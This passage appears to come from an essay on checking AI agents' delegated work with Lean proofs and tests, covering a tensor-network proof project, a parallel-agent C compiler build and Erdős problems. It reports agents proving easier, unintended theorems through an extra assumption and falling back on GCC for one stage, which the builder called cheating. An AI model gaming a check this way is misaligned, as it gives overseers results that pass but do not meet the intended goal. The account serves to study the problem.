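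The project built up about 450 notes, some of which listed statements the agents had found to be false, with a counterexample for each. When Lean rejects a proof, the agent learns that the attempt failed, but not whether the statement is false or just hard to prove. Without a note saying the statement is false, the next agent might spend another session trying to prove it.

Lean could check the result, so nobody had to approve the method beforehand. Lu and colleagues first asked for the theorem without supplying any papers, and the agents proved a special case with a result from algebra that physicists don't normally use for it. The full theorem required more context. A single review article wasn't enough, so the researchers also supplied the original papers.

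### Letting tests hand out the work

Programmers rarely prove that their code is correct, but they can test it by running it on examples. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 used tests to divide up the work on a compiler, a large program that translates code people write into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

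There was no orchestrator. Each agent started with an empty context window, read the project's progress notes and picked something that didn't work yet, usually a failing test. To claim it, the agent saved a small text file with the task's name. If two agents chose the same task, the software made the second agent pick another.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent moved on to making the compiler work on a different open-source program. The agents then got stuck compiling the Linux kernel. This is effectively one huge test, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which made them no more useful than a single agent.

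Carlini brought in GCC, an established compiler that already handles the kernel correctly. The new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. If one file among 1,000 were faulty, halving the selection each time would find it in about ten rounds. Different agents had different selections, so they found different faults and could work in parallel again.

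GCC gave the agents feedback on parts of the kernel that the kernel alone did not provide, much as the clicks in Simon's safe show when each dial is set correctly. The method's one gap was pairs of files that failed together although each worked alone. A selection containing a tenth of the files includes both members of a given pair only about 1% of the time, so the agents needed another technique to find these pairs.

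Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' surroundings. He warns that the check has to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. A little arithmetic shows why. If a share $a$ of attempts are right and always pass, and a wrong attempt passes with probability $b$, then the share of passing attempts that are right is

$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)b}.$$

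Suppose the test lets through 1% of wrong attempts. If one attempt in 20 is right, 84% of those that pass are right. If one in 1,000 is right, only 9% of those that pass are. So even if a test works for easy jobs, most of what passes can be wrong on hard ones, where a delegator would most like to try many times and keep what passes.

The finished compiler also had faults that its tests didn't measure or that testing couldn't fix. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one to merge duplicates. The compiler's output for one stage of starting Linux on common PC processors was almost twice the permitted size, so the agents used GCC for that stage, which Carlini considered cheating.

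Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises a generally positive review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner. Lattner thinks design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding.

The project also had the unusual advantage of large test collections that other people had already written for C compilers, and a trustworthy compiler, GCC, to compare against. A delegator will seldom have a reference like GCC for something nobody has built before.

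### Making sure the statement is right

Checking a result against a statement helps only if the statement is right. Bolan and colleagues note that Lean may accept a correct proof of a badly written theorem, and that only human review guards against this. Wrong statements are a more common danger than bugs in Lean's checker. Such bugs can let a false statement through, but they are rare, and independent checkers can catch them.

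The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some were unclear. To work out the most sensible version of each of these, Bloom had to know what Erdős was probably interested in.

In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of one of these problems, number 124. Lean had checked that the proof was valid, but not that it answered Erdős's question. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that someone who cares about Erdős's problems first needed to confirm the formal statement, because there seemed to be an issue with it.

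This kind of review is at least reusable, because once experts have got a problem's formal statement right, a program can check any number of attempts. Epoch AI has built a benchmark from 68 open Erdős problems, and uses Lean to check the solutions because checking proofs in ordinary language takes so much labour. According to Epoch AI, Bloom chose the problems, and the Lean statement of each is public.

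Many jobs have no precise statement to check the result against. The tea shop's owner can test postage against 500 orders, but can't test whether an email sounds friendly. The owner could also test that the checkout page never asks for a phone number, but only after realising that a developer might not know the rule. Someone who writes a full set of tests needs to know the goal, the constraints and the conventions, which is the same context that the tests are meant to save the worker from learning.

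In the tensor network project, the agents wrote the statements as well as the proofs. They repeatedly proved theorems that were correct but not the intended ones. The worst mistake was an extra assumption near the beginning. Physicists can normalise the matrices in either of two ways, but usually not in both at once. The agents assumed both, which made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a small class of cases. The agents had built many lemmas on this assumption before the researchers noticed it.

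In another case, the agents treated a sum of powers as if it settled down to a non-zero limit. For weights of 1 and −1, the sum is

$$1^N + (-1)^N,$$

which keeps alternating between 0 and 2 as $N$ grows. The proof was valid for the cases it covered, but it left out some that the theorem should include. The agents could also go wrong by taking a statement too literally. They once wrote about 2,000 lines of code and a whole chapter of the blueprint about chains with no particles and matrices with no entries.

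An automated reviewer compared the Lean statements with the papers, but people still had to review the blueprint six times, and each round found 10 to 30 problems. The researchers pointed out which statements were wrong and left the repairs to the agents. Because the researchers didn't need to read the proofs, the review took much less work than checking 62,000 lines of code, but it still required knowing the physics well enough to recognise a true theorem that was not the one they wanted.
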